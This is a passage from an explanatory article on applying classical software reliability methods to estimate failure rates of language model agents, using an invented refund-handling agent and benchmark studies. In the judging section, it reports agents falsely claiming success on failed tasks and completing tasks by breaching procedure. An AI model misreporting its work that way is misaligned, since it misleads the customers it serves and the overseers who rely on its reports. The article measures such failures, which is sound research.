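# Can classical software reliability methods estimate the failure rates of language model agents?

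## What a software failure rate is, and what changes with an agent

The American National Standards Institute defines software reliability, roughly, as the probability that a program runs without failure for a stated period in a stated environment. Engineers have spent about fifty years developing ways to estimate this probability for systems such as aircraft controls and nuclear protection systems. Language model agents now change code and deal with customers, and the people who buy and sell them would like similar estimates. Whether the old methods can provide them depends on whether their assumptions hold for agents.

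### Faults, failures and rates

A *failure* is an event in which the system does not deliver the required service. A *fault* is a defect in the system that causes failures on certain inputs. For example, if a billing program miscalculates any order of more than 999 items, the fault is there from the first day, but the program fails only when somebody places such an order.

For systems that handle separate tasks, the basic measure is the *failure probability per task*, p, which is the chance that the next task drawn from real use fails. (The classical literature calls a task a "demand" and p the "probability of failure on demand".) Systems that run continuously need a rate instead, the *failure intensity*, which is the expected number of failures per hour or other unit of exposure. Targets vary widely. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, give targets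 of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours for the software that flies an airliner and one failure in 10,000 demands for some nuclear protection systems.

A user often cares less about the next task than about a long run of them. The reliability over N future tasks is the chance that all N succeed:

R(N) = (1 − p)^N

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to language models, with p as the special case of a single task. Under the formula, a system that fails one task in a hundred has a 90% chance of completing ten tasks without a failure, a 37% chance of completing a hundred, and about one chance in 23,000 of completing a thousand. The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, so that the outcome of one does not change the chances of the next,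 and that the system and its pattern of use have not changed since p was estimated.

### Why a deterministic program has a failure probability

It may seem odd to describe software failures with probabilities. The National Research Council's *Software Reliability Growth* (2015) notes that software, unlike hardware, does not wear out and gives the same result each time for the same inputs. The billing program, for example, always handles an order of 10 items correctly and an order of 1,000 incorrectly.

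The answer of Littlewood and Strigini is that the determinism belongs to the fault, while the uncertainty belongs to the sequence of inputs. Nobody knows which orders will arrive next month. Nor does anybody know where the remaining faults are, since the developers would otherwise have fixed them. So even a perfectly repeatable program fails at times that no one can predict, and its failure probability is a sum over the possible tasks:

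p = Σ P(x) · f(x)

Here P(x) is the probability that task x comes up in use, and f(x) is 1 if the program fails on x and 0 otherwise. The distribution P is the *operational profile*. If one order in 10,000 at a wholesaler exceeds 999 items, the wholesaler's p is 0.0001. A florist running the same program may have a p of zero. This is the sense in which Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, calls reliability a property of the use as well as of the software.

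### Why counting bugs does not measure reliability

The best-known evidence is E. N. Adams's 1984 analysis of faults in nine IBM software products. Adams sorted the faults into eight classes by how long the product would run, on average, before a given fault caused a failure. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reprints the figures. The first three columns below give them for one product, with Adams's months converted to years. The last column gives each class's share of the total failure rate, calculated by multiplying its share of the faults by how often such a fault causes a failure, then dividing by the total for all classes.

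| Class | Mean running time before a fault in the class causes a failure | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 years | 34.2% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 1,580 years | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 500 years | 17.8% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 158 years | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 50 years | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 6 | 16 years | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| 7 | 5 years | 1.2% | 23.1% |
| 8 | 1.6 years | 0.7% | 42.5% |

About a third of the faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use, and together they account for less than 1% of the failures. Fewer than 2% of the faults account for about two thirds of the failures. The other eight products have a similar spread of faults. IBM could observe 5,000-year faults because many customers ran the same product, and across a thousand machines such a fault causes a failure about once in five years. According to Zhao, removing a single five-year fault lowers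 the failure rate by 0.2 failures a year, while removing a hundred 5,000-year faults lowers it by 0.02.

Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, points out that Adams's well-known data set is tiny, and that it is still used because hardly any other public fault data record how much people used the software. However, the argument does not depend on the exact percentages. If some faults cause failures far more often than others, a count of faults, found or remaining, is a poor measure of how often a user will encounter one.

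This is also why testers have to decide what a test is for. In *debug testing*, they look for faults, so they choose hard and suspicious cases. In *acceptance testing*, they treat the system as if it were already in service and ask whether the evidence supports a stated failure rate. Zhao compares debug testing to driving lessons, where the instructor keeps returning to the manoeuvres that go badly, and acceptance testing to the driving examination. A failure rate from debug testing applies only to the tester's chosen cases, unless the tester knows how much more often each kind of case appeared in the test than it does in service and reweights the results. In Zhao's view, language model benchmarks made up of difficult tasks chosen to expose weaknesses are closer to debug testing. Others are designed for representative coverage, though that alone does not show that they match anyone's actual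 use.

### Three classical methods

*Testing under an operational profile* is the purest form of acceptance testing. The assessor estimates how often each kind of task occurs in use, draws test tasks at random in those proportions, and uses the share that fail to estimate p.

*Reliability growth models* are statistical models that forecast a program's future failure rate from its debugging history. Developers record how long the program runs before each failure, fix the fault that caused it and run the program again. The model is then fitted to the lengthening gaps between failures. Littlewood describes the method as a sophisticated kind of extrapolation, which works only if the trend continues and the test cases resemble real use.

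*N-version programming* is meant to lower the failure rate by having separate teams write programs to the same specification and using the majority output. If the versions failed independently, three mediocre programs would be very reliable together. Knight and Leveson tested this independence assumption in the 1980s.

### What an agent is

An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with instructions (its prompt) and tools, so that it takes actions as well as answering. At each step, the model receives the whole record so far and produces text, which may include a call to a tool. The surrounding code carries out the call, adds the result to the record and runs the model again. An assessor has to evaluate the model, prompt, tools and code together.

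Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. The shop rents the model from a supplier and has written a prompt that contains its refund policy. The agent has four tools, which let it look up an order, read the customer's past refunds, make a payment, or pass the case to a member of staff. A task begins when a customer opens a request. It ends when the agent pays, refuses or hands the case over, the customer gives up, or the conversation reaches a set limit. A *run* is one attempt by the agent at a task. The shop clears the agent's memory after each task.

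The shop is invented, but the agent's job is standard. Zhao works through a similar example, a billing assistant that cannot act on accounts. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses two benchmarks, one of which simulates customer service with refunds, bookings and cancellations. Wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation across the models tested.

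### The same task can succeed and fail

The billing program always gave the same result for the same input, but the refund agent may approve a request on Monday and refuse an identical one on Tuesday. Some of this variation is deliberate. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible token at each step. A setting called *temperature* controls how often the system picks less probable tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable one, which should make the output repeatable.

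In practice it does not. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve configurations of coding agents, built on three open models, ten times on each of 500 software repair tasks, for 60,000 runs in all. At temperature zero, one of the agents solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks across the ten rounds.

The root cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions matters: (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes the changes in order to batching. A server processes requests from many users together, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, changes the order of the additions. This shifts the last digits of the probabilities,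 which can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. According to the article, the server's calculation is repeatable given exactly the same set of requests, which contradicts a common explanation that the many cores of a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order and so add things up differently each time.

Thinking Machines sent one model the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new calculations were slower, and in a separate trial on a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42.

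This requires only a small change to the classical definition. In the sum for p, f(x) becomes the chance that the agent fails on task x, which can be any value from 0 to 1, and p is still the chance that the next task fails. Ordinary programs can also fail unpredictably. Littlewood notes that their failures are often hard to reproduce because they depend on what other programs on the same computer are doing, which is similar to an agent's failures depending on other users' requests in the same batch.

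With an agent, however, p alone doesn't show whether failures are confined to certain tasks or spread across all of them. An agent that always fails on a fifth of the tasks and never on the rest has the same p as one that fails a fifth of the time on every task, but retrying helps only the second. Real agents seem to lie in between. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested at its normal temperature succeeded on 34.4% of single attempts. It would have solved about 0.5% of the tasks on all five attempts if every task had the same chance of success, and 34.4% if each task always had the same outcome. It actually solved 15.5%. The models in that study were fairly weak, but Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times on much stronger ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found only modest consistency.

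### Instructions in ordinary language

A conventional refund program would offer a form with an order number and a list of reasons. The agent accepts whatever the customer writes, so the same case can arrive as "the kettle arrived cracked" or "your courier wrecked my kettle". Rabanser and colleagues gave 15 models reworded versions of the same tasks and found that the loss of accuracy varied considerably between models. Most of the models coped well when the researchers made the tools time out or return errors, so rewording was harder for many of them. A server that always returned the same output for the same input would not remove this variation, because a new wording is a new input. If the shop tests each kind of request in only one wording, it leaves much of the real variation untested.

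The shop's own instructions are similarly vague. "Be generous with loyal customers" is a reasonable instruction for an employee, but a tester can't use it to draw a firm line between a correct refund and a failure.

### Actions that change what comes next

Small differences between runs grow because each tool result goes into the record that the model reads next. Bjarnason and colleagues compared two runs of one agent on the same repair task at temperature zero. The runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

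Within a task, this does not invalidate the formula for R(N), which counts the whole task once regardless of what happens inside it. It becomes a problem when one task affects another. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues limit their method to models that start each task afresh, and state that agents whose tasks depend on one another through memory or tools break the independence assumption and need a different kind of model. Clearing the refund agent's memory partly meets this condition, but it does not clear the shop's accounts. If the agent wrongly records a refund as paid, that entry will still be there when the same customer writes again, making the second task more likely to fail.

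### A system that does not stay put

The formula also holds only if the system stays as it was during the tests. The owner of a conventional program mostly decides when it changes, but the refund agent's model belongs to a supplier, who may replace or retire it. According to Zhao, changes to the prompt, the settings for choosing tokens, the filters and even the routing of requests between servers can also invalidate earlier evidence. Zhao cites Chen and colleagues, who in 2023 found substantial differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. The shop could therefore measure p carefully in March and be running an agent with a different p in June, without having changed anything itself.

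## Deciding what counts as a failure, and how errors in judging distort the rate

To estimate p, the refund shop has to count failures. Researchers disagree about whether an agent's failures are definite enough to count.

### Whether the classical definition fits agents

Rabanser and colleagues argue that the classical definition of reliability does not yet fit agents. The definition assumes a clear idea of failure, a known distribution of tasks and a bounded set of operating conditions, and they think agents have none of these. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, or produce a result that looks fine but breaks an unstated rule. It may encounter web pages, tools and requests that its designers never listed, while the software, data and users around it keep changing. Any failure probability would then depend on assumptions that the field has not agreed on. So they measure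 things they can define now, such as how often repeated runs of a task end the same way. They add that software reliability engineering also began with engineers counting defects before there was a mature theory.

Zhao holds that the concept of reliability still applies and only the modelling gets harder. Older systems already had milder forms of the same problems. The reference labels for an image classifier can be wrong, for example, and experts may have to reconstruct an incident with a self-driving car before they can classify it. Zhao asks the assessor to define failure for particular users, with stated requirements and conditions, rather than for agents in general. If the evidence can't support a figure, Zhao would accept a cautious bound or a statement that the claim is unsupported.

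Rabanser and colleagues also want formal definitions eventually, so the two positions differ mainly about the order of work. Zhao writes about language model services rather than full agents, and concedes that agents need a further framework because an assessor must consider their intermediate actions and side effects as well as the final answer.

Zhao's position seems stronger for a single product. The refund shop can write down what it counts as a failure, even though nobody could do so for every agent. The objection of Rabanser and colleagues still applies to general figures, such as a supplier's claim that a model is "99% reliable" without specifying the job. However, Zhao's approach works only if independent assessors who read the same definition would count the same failures, and Zhao treats whether they would as an open question.

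### What the shop has to settle before it counts

The first step in counting failures is to decide where each task begins and ends. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses to pay a customer on Monday, then pays when the customer writes again on Tuesday. The shop could record this as one successful task, or as one failure followed by one success.

The shop also has to decide how to score each way in which a task can end. Suppose that in 1,000 tasks the agent settles 900 itself, 5 of them wrongly. It passes 70 to staff, although the refund policy required this for only 50. Another 20 customers give up, and 10 conversations reach the length limit. The same log then supports very different failure rates:

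| What the shop counts as a failure | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments and wrong refusals | 5 | 0.5% |
| The above, plus unnecessary handovers | 25 | 2.5% |
| The above, plus abandoned and cut-off conversations | 55 | 5.5% |
| Anything that the agent did not settle correctly by itself | 105 | 10.5% |

If handovers never count as failures, an agent can reach a failure rate of zero by handing over every case. If they always count, the shop penalises the agent for following a policy that sends large refunds to staff. The assessor should therefore judge each handover against the policy. The same question arises when models decline to answer. Zhao cites experiments by Zhou and colleagues in which models trained to follow instructions avoided fewer questions than others, but gave plausible wrong answers more often. Whether that makes them more reliable depends partly on how the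 assessor scores avoidance.

The shop also needs a rule for conversations that reach a limit. In one part of a benchmark that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined, the surrounding code, rather than an agent, produced the scored answer in almost half of the runs. The paper recommends reporting such runs separately from the agent's own errors, which helps developers see what to fix. But the shop should include these runs in p, because a customer still waiting for a refund has been let down whether the agent made an error or the conversation reached a limit.

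An agent can also reach a correct result improperly, for example by paying a refund without checking the customer's identity. Such cases may be common. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) reports that Cao and colleagues found breaches of procedure in between 27% and 78% of the recorded successes on a customer service benchmark. A shop that looks only at final results would count all of these as successes.

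Failures also differ in severity. Rabanser and colleagues weight violations at 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so 40 minor violations in 1,000 tasks produce the same safety score as 10 severe ones. They keep this score out of their overall reliability figure because averages can hide rare disasters. Giving each class of failure its own p is safer. The shop might have one class for clumsy replies and needless handovers, another for wrong payments and refusals, and a third for showing one customer another's data. Zhao's example of a reliability claim likewise covers only serious failures, which include falsely telling a customer that a problem is solved.

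### How judging errors distort a low failure rate

An *oracle* is the procedure that decides whether an outcome was a failure. It may be a script, a human reviewer or another language model acting as a judge. Its *sensitivity*, s, is the share of real failures that it catches. Its *false-alarm rate*, a, is the share of acceptable outcomes that it wrongly marks as failures. The observed failure rate, q, is then:

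q = p · s + (1 − p) · a

Suppose the refund agent fails on 0.5% of tasks, and a model judge catches 90% of the failures but wrongly flags 2% of the successes. In 100,000 tasks, the judge catches 450 of the 500 failures and also flags 1,990 of the 99,500 successes. The observed failure rate is therefore 2.44%, about five times the true rate, and more than 80% of the flagged tasks were successes.

When failures are common, the measured failure rate is too low instead of too high. With this judge, missed failures outnumber false alarms once the true failure rate p exceeds about 17%, so an agent that fails 40% of the time appears to fail 37.2% of the time. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same reversal for accuracy scores. A judge that is good enough for comparing weak agents can therefore give a badly misleading failure rate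 for a strong one.

If the shop knows s and a, it can solve the equation for p:

p = (q − a) / (s − a)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for failure rates. In the example, the correction gives (0.0244 − 0.02) / (0.9 − 0.02) = 0.005, which is the true failure rate.

In practice the shop has to estimate a, the judge's false-alarm rate. Suppose its staff check 500 good outcomes and find that the judge flagged 10 of them, or 2%. The real rate could easily be 1.5% or 2.5%. At 1.5% the corrected p is about 1.1%, and at 2.5% it is slightly below zero, which is impossible. Even if the judge has scored an unlimited number of tasks, the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives a 95% margin of about 1.4 percentage points either side of the 0.5%.

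This happens because p is well below the false-alarm rate, a. Most of q is then false alarms, so the correction subtracts a from a number almost the same size, and a small error in a becomes a large error in p. By the same formula, narrowing the margin to 0.1 points would require people to check about 96,000 good outcomes. Without the judge, they would need to check a random sample of about 19,000 tasks and count the failures. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labelled answers produce an interval ten points wide. That may be precise enough to compare mediocre agents, but not to check a claimed failure rate of 0.5%.

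A weak judge makes s − a small. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction then becomes unstable and the intervals can widen sharply. For instance, if the sensitivity is 20% and the false-alarm rate is 5%, the formula divides by 0.15, which multiplies any error in the numerator by nearly seven.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For a film catalogue, three of the four corrected rates had impossible values below zero because one of the judge's two error rates was estimated from only three labelled examples. The judge's overall error rate also varied from 2.3% on films to 21.8% on Amazon products, so an assessor can't safely reuse error rates measured on one kind of task for another.

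A less laborious remedy is to have people check every task that the judge flags. In the refund example, they would review 2,440 of the 100,000 tasks, discard the false alarms and keep 450 real failures. The shop would still need to know the judge's sensitivity, because another 50 failures would be among the 97,560 tasks that the judge passed.

### How often oracles are wrong

Even a fixed answer key can be wrong. Tau-bench, the customer service benchmark that Rabanser and colleagues used, compares the final state of a simulated company's database with a key. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the benchmark's 50 airline tasks and corrected the keys for 24 of them. One original key included a $150 payment to a customer for a delayed flight, although the airline's policy allowed this only after a change or cancellation. An agent therefore had to break the policy to pass the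 task.

Cuadron and colleagues estimate that such errors would make even a perfect agent appear to fail about 30% of the airline tasks. When they corrected the keys and clarified vague instructions, GPT-5's failure rate on those tasks fell from 54.7% to 21.1%, though part of that drop may come from the clearer instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues left out the 24 faulty tasks, the agents' stated confidence also matched their results better. The old keys had made some agents look overconfident when they were right.

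Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures and judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. In 16 cases the checker had rejected an acceptable outcome, and in 7 the task was impossible, for example because a website demanded proof that the visitor was human. Scripts that inspected records in a business system made no detectable errors in 24 cases, while a benchmark that relied partly on matching the text of answers was wrong in 5 of 23. The agents in these samples had many real failures. For an agent that rarely fails, wrong verdicts from the same checkers would make up a much larger share of recorded failures.

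Checking the state of a system also seems to work better than asking a model to judge the run. On 120 computer tasks in *OpenComputer* (2026), a script that read the application's state matched human verdicts on 113, while a model judge matched them on 95. The judge could miss small but important details, such as two words typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of separate cells. For the refund agent, the equivalent check is to look in the payment records, which show whether the agent issued a refund but not whether it should have.

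Model judges have particular trouble when an agent claims to have done something that it hasn't. Advani calls this *false success* and studied 1,730 failed runs by eight families of models on a successor to tau-bench. Agents falsely claimed success in 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail ones. Advani also tested five judge models with several different prompts. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65 at telling these runs from real successes, apparently because they treated a confident closing message as evidence. According to Cuadron and colleagues, the successor benchmark kept the faulty airline and retail keys, so some of the "false" successes may have been real. The faulty keys don't explain Advani's similar result on a separate benchmark of personal apps, where agents recorded success in 76% of the failed runs that included an explicit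 verdict.

The sensitivity in the formula has to be that of the whole checking process, including how a company uses its judge model's output. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In 100 test conversations, the automatic check flagged nothing, while human review confirmed 23 defects. No correction can help here, because an observed rate of zero gives a corrected rate of zero or less. The judge model wrote notes about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the code that decided whether a conversation passed never read them.

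Human reviewers miss failures too. When two people independently reviewed 80 of the coffee agent's conversations, one flagged 15 and the other flagged 9, and they agreed on 8 of these. Most of the conversations flagged by just one reviewer had real defects that the other had overlooked. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 runs that earlier human reviewers had passed and found 8 failures.

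People agree fairly well about whether a task was completed. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), pairs of reviewers gave the same verdict on 89% to 99% of runs, depending on the agent. They agree less about individual steps. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three trained annotators reached only moderate agreement about which steps were errors. The agreement on outcomes partly supports Zhao, since independent assessors can often count the same failed outcomes. But even at 99% agreement, reviewers disagree on 1% of runs, which is twice the failure rate the refund shop is trying to measure.

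### Failures that nobody reports

Once the agent is in service, the shop may rely on complaints as its oracle, but their sensitivity differs for each kind of failure. A customer who receives too much money has little reason to complain. Suppose the 500 failures in 100,000 tasks consist of 200 overpayments, 200 wrongful refusals and 100 payments that the agent promised but never made, and that customers report 2%, 30% and 60% respectively. The shop hears about 124 failures and concludes that p is about 0.12%, a quarter of the true figure. It also concludes that overpayments are 3% of its failures, when they are 40%. Complaints from customers whom the agent rightly refused would distort these estimates further.

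False success can delay even the complaints that do arrive, because the customer believes the refund is on its way. Advani found it in only 3% of failures on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. The telecom tasks may differ in other ways, and Advani does not claim to have shown what caused the low rate. Still, the shop can easily compare each promised refund with its payment records. That would not catch overpayments or wrongful refusals, so reviewers also need to examine a random sample of tasks that nobody complained about.

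## Testing on the tasks that users bring: the operational profile

Even if every test result is judged correctly, the results give the refund shop's p only if the tests resemble the requests that customers will bring. John Musa, one of the founders of software reliability engineering, developed a way to make tests match real use and explained it for testers in *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, on the website StickyMinds. His example is an AT&T service that forwards a subscriber's phone calls and faxes.

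### From a list of tasks to a failure rate

Musa first divides the system's work into *operations*, which are complete jobs such as forwarding a fax or storing a new phone number. The profile then assigns a probability to each operation rather than to every possible input. For example, in slides by Musa (1999), answered voice calls to subscribers without a pager make up 18% of operations, and unanswered ones make up 17%.

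In Musa's experience, somebody on the business side usually has data on these probabilities, although software teams often worry that they can't find them out. The data may come from an earlier release, a similar product, or the business case, which had to predict how much people would use each function. If no data are available, the team can make a reasonable guess, and Musa thinks that even an inaccurate profile is far better than none. That is sound advice for deciding where to focus testing, but it is riskier for estimating p, because an error in the profile directly affects the estimate.

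The testers then divide their tests in the same proportions. For the call-forwarding service, 85 of the 500 test cases (17%) tested fax forwarding. Within each operation, the testers choose with equal probability among the kinds of input that the program processes differently. One such kind is a forwarding number in the local calling area.

The sum for p can then run over classes of task instead of single tasks:

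p = Σ p_k · θ_k

Here p_k is the share of tasks that belong to class k, and θ_k is the probability that the system fails on a task from that class. Suppose the refund shop sorts its requests into four classes:

| Kind of request | Share of tasks (p_k) | Failure probability (θ_k) | Contribution to p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged or wrong item | 50% | 0.2% | 0.10% |
| Missing parcel | 30% | 0.3% | 0.09% |
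| Customer changed their mind | 18% | 0.5% | 0.09% |
| Order paid partly by gift card | 2% | 11% | 0.22% |
| All requests | 100% | | 0.50% |

Gift-card orders are 2% of the tasks but cause 44% of the failures. If they rise to 8% of tasks after Christmas, p more than doubles to 1.1%, even though the agent is no worse at any class of task. The shop can calculate this without running new tests, which is a good reason to record results by class.

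### Testing rare classes more often

If the shop runs 1,000 tests in proportion to use, only 20 will involve gift cards, and about two of those will fail, which is too few to estimate the largest term in the sum well. The shop could instead run 200 gift-card tests and divide the other 800 among the remaining classes in their usual proportions. It would then expect about 22 gift-card failures and 2.3 others, for a raw failure rate of 2.4%, nearly five times the rate in actual use.

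To correct this, the shop weights each result by its class's share of actual use divided by its share of the tests. A gift-card failure counts as 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.1 of a failure, and any other failure counts as 0.98 / 0.80 = 1.225. The weighted total is 5 failures in 1,000, or 0.5%. This is a simple case of *importance sampling*. In general, if the tester draws task x with probability Q(x) and users bring it with probability P(x), the weight is P(x) / Q(x).

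Oversampling a class too heavily can make the estimate of p less precise. In this example, 1,000 tests that include 200 gift-card orders estimate p about as precisely as 1,300 tests in proportion to use. If 500 of the 1,000 tests are gift-card orders, the estimate is only about as precise as one from 860 proportional tests, because too few tests remain for the classes that make up 98% of the tasks.

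A developer can use the same weighting to reuse results from debug testing, but Zhao adds that the tests must include every kind of task the claim covers. Weighting cannot make up for a kind of task that nobody tested. Zhao also advises checking for extreme weights, which can let a few results dominate the estimate.

### HIP-LLM: combining classes with limited evidence

The calculations so far treat each θ_k as known, but the shop has to estimate it from a limited number of tests. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues developed a *Bayesian* method for this called HIP-LLM (Hierarchical Imprecise Probability for Large Language Models). The assessor starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes which success rates seem plausible before testing, and uses the test results to update it to a *posterior*.

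HIP-LLM divides tasks into domains, such as coding, and divides each domain into subdomains, such as basic Python and data science. The method treats domains as independent, so results in law do not affect estimates for coding. Subdomains within a domain share a prior, because a model that is good at one kind of programming is probably good at another.

The shared prior has a mean, μ, and a strength, ν, which is the number of imaginary tests that it is worth. HIP-LLM works with successes, but the arithmetic is the same for failures. If the system fails F of N tests in a subdomain, then for given values of μ and ν the estimated failure probability is:

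(F + μν) / (N + ν)

Suppose the shop's four classes share a prior with a mean failure probability of 1% and a strength of 30 tests. If 2 of 20 gift-card tests fail, the estimate is (2 + 0.3) / 50 = 4.6%, less than half the true 11%. With 22 failures in 200 tests, the estimate rises to 9.7%. Sharing information makes the estimates more stable when the classes are alike, but it can hide one unusually bad class. HIP-LLM reduces this risk by learning μ and ν from the results, though a handful of tests per class provides little data for this.

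The assessor must also say which values of μ and ν are plausible. HIP-LLM uses a Beta distribution with parameters a and b for μ, and a Gamma distribution with parameters c and d for ν. Experts rarely have a good reason to choose exact values for a, b, c and d, so they give ranges. The method then computes a posterior for many combinations of values within those ranges and reports the lowest and highest results, which form the *reliability envelope*.

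For example, suppose a coin lands heads in 3 of 10 flips. If the prior counts as two imaginary heads and two imaginary tails, the estimated probability of heads is 5/14, or 0.36. If the assessor allows any prior with one to three imaginary heads and one to three imaginary tails, the estimate ranges from 0.29 to 0.43.

The ranges for a and b need to be chosen with care, because they can make the set of priors more pessimistic than the assessor intended. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider an assessor who expects a success rate between 80% and 90%, and translate this into ranges of 8 to 18 for a and 2 to 4 for b. The mean of the distribution is a / (a + b), so these ranges also allow a = 8 and b = 4, which gives a mean of 67%, below the range the assessor expected.

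HIP-LLM combines the subdomain posteriors using each subdomain's share of its domain, then combines the domain-level results using each domain's share of overall use.

### What changes when the mix of tasks changes

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried HIP-LLM on four models and four benchmarks. The coding domain contained basic Python problems and data science problems. The reasoning domain contained BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H, which has multiple-choice reading questions for secondary school pupils. The models solved between 42% and 49% of the problems in each coding set. They correctly answered between 82% and 91% of the questions in each reading set, except for GPT-4o, which scored 55.2% on RACE-H.

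The researchers based the profile on dataset sizes, which made reading 85% of the tasks and coding 15%. With these weights, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an overall success rate of about 81%. Swapping the two weights would lower it to about 54%.

They also varied the mix of the two reading tests. The figures below come from applying three mixes to the models' measured accuracies:

| Share of BoolQ / RACE-H | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
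|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 87.3% | 89.4% |
| 50% / 50% | 73.1% | 87.0% |
| 10% / 90% | 58.8% | 84.6% |

The two models would perform about equally for a buyer whose work resembles BoolQ, but GPT-4o would be far worse for one whose work resembles RACE-H. GPT-4o's chance of completing ten independent tasks without a mistake is 26% with the first mix and 0.5% with the last.

Zhao notes that these profiles were illustrative. They were not measured from real use. GPT-4o is also an old model, and its low score on RACE-H is odd, because the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 82.0% on the same test. Part of the gap may come from how the researchers ran or scored the test. The paper also gives GPT-4o an 80% or higher chance of success on the next task, but the accuracies and weights in the paper imply about 68%. The example correctly shows how a profile affects a failure rate, but it is weak evidence about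 GPT-4o.

In a separate simulation, the researchers knew the true success rate (58.6%) and the true profile. With the smaller of two sample sizes, a simple Bayesian model without shared priors had an error of 1.3 percentage points when it used dataset sizes as the profile and 0.8 points when it used the true profile. HIP-LLM's error with the true profile ranged from 0.4 to 1.2 points, depending on the prior, so it was not clearly more accurate than the simple model. Its main advantage was showing how much the estimate depended on the prior. The results for the larger sample size are hard to use because some of HIP-LLM's central estimates lie outside their own 90% intervals.

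An envelope can also be narrow and still exclude the true rate. HIP-LLM's formulas treat the operational profile as fixed, although the framework allows uncertain weights. With the dataset-size profile and the smaller samples, the envelope of central estimates ran from 57.1% to 57.5%, and the true rate was outside it.

### Estimating the profile from a log

The shop can estimate its profile by sorting a sample of past requests into classes. The *imprecise Dirichlet model* is one way to allow for a limited sample. Coolen and Utkin's *Imprecise Reliability* covers it in an overview of reliability methods that use lower and upper probabilities. Troffaes and Coolen (2009) apply it to failure data in *Applying the imprecise Dirichlet model in cases with partial observations and dependencies*.

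The model adds s imaginary tasks to the M tasks in the log, without saying which classes they belong to. (This s is unrelated to the sensitivity of a judge.) If m_k of the logged tasks belong to class k, its estimated share is lowest when none of the imaginary tasks fall in that class and highest when all of them do:

lower bound = m_k / (s + M)

upper bound = (m_k + s) / (s + M)

The assessor chooses s, usually 1 or 2. Suppose the shop logs 1,000 requests, of which 20 involve gift cards, and the assessor sets s to 2. The bounds for gift cards are 20/1,002 and 22/1,002, or 2.0% and 2.2%. If the other classes match the earlier table, p is between 0.50% and 0.52%. With only 100 logged requests in the same proportions, p is between 0.49% and 0.71%.

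Under the model, a class of tasks that never appeared in the log can also have a share of up to s / (s + M). If the agent always fails on tasks in that class, the upper limit for p rises to 0.70% with 1,000 logged requests and to 2.5% with 100.

However, these are bounds on the best estimate of each share, and they leave out most of the random variation in which requests arrived. When 20 of 1,000 requests involve gift cards, a standard 95% interval for the long-run share runs from about 1.3% to 3.1%. That would put p between about 0.4% and 0.6%, a much wider range than the model's. Even this interval assumes that the requests are independent. If one faulty batch of kettles produced 40 of the complaints, the log contains less information than the same number of independent requests would.

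Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo (2020), in *Reliability assessment of service-based software under operational profile uncertainty*, deal with this more fully by using Bayesian inference for both the profile and the failures in each class. They tried the method on real web services and discuss two problems the shop also has, which are that the profile differs from the one used in testing and that it keeps changing. The method needs information about how to divide the possible inputs into classes, and free-text inputs are harder to divide.

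### Variation inside a class

Musa's method of choosing equally among kinds of input works best when testers know which differences matter to the program. A calculator that ignores spaces will treat "17+25" and "17 + 25" identically, so testing both is pointless. But a language model may respond differently to two equivalent requests. Zhao cites Sclar and colleagues, who changed only the format of the prompts given to LLaMA-2-13B, an early open model, and found accuracy differences of up to 76 percentage points.

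That result shows how much format can matter, but not how often it causes failures in use, since nobody knows how many users write in the worst format. Zhao therefore adds a second distribution, K_u(x | d), which is the probability that a user from population u expresses task d as the particular input x. If f(x) is the chance of failure on that input, the failure probability for the task is:

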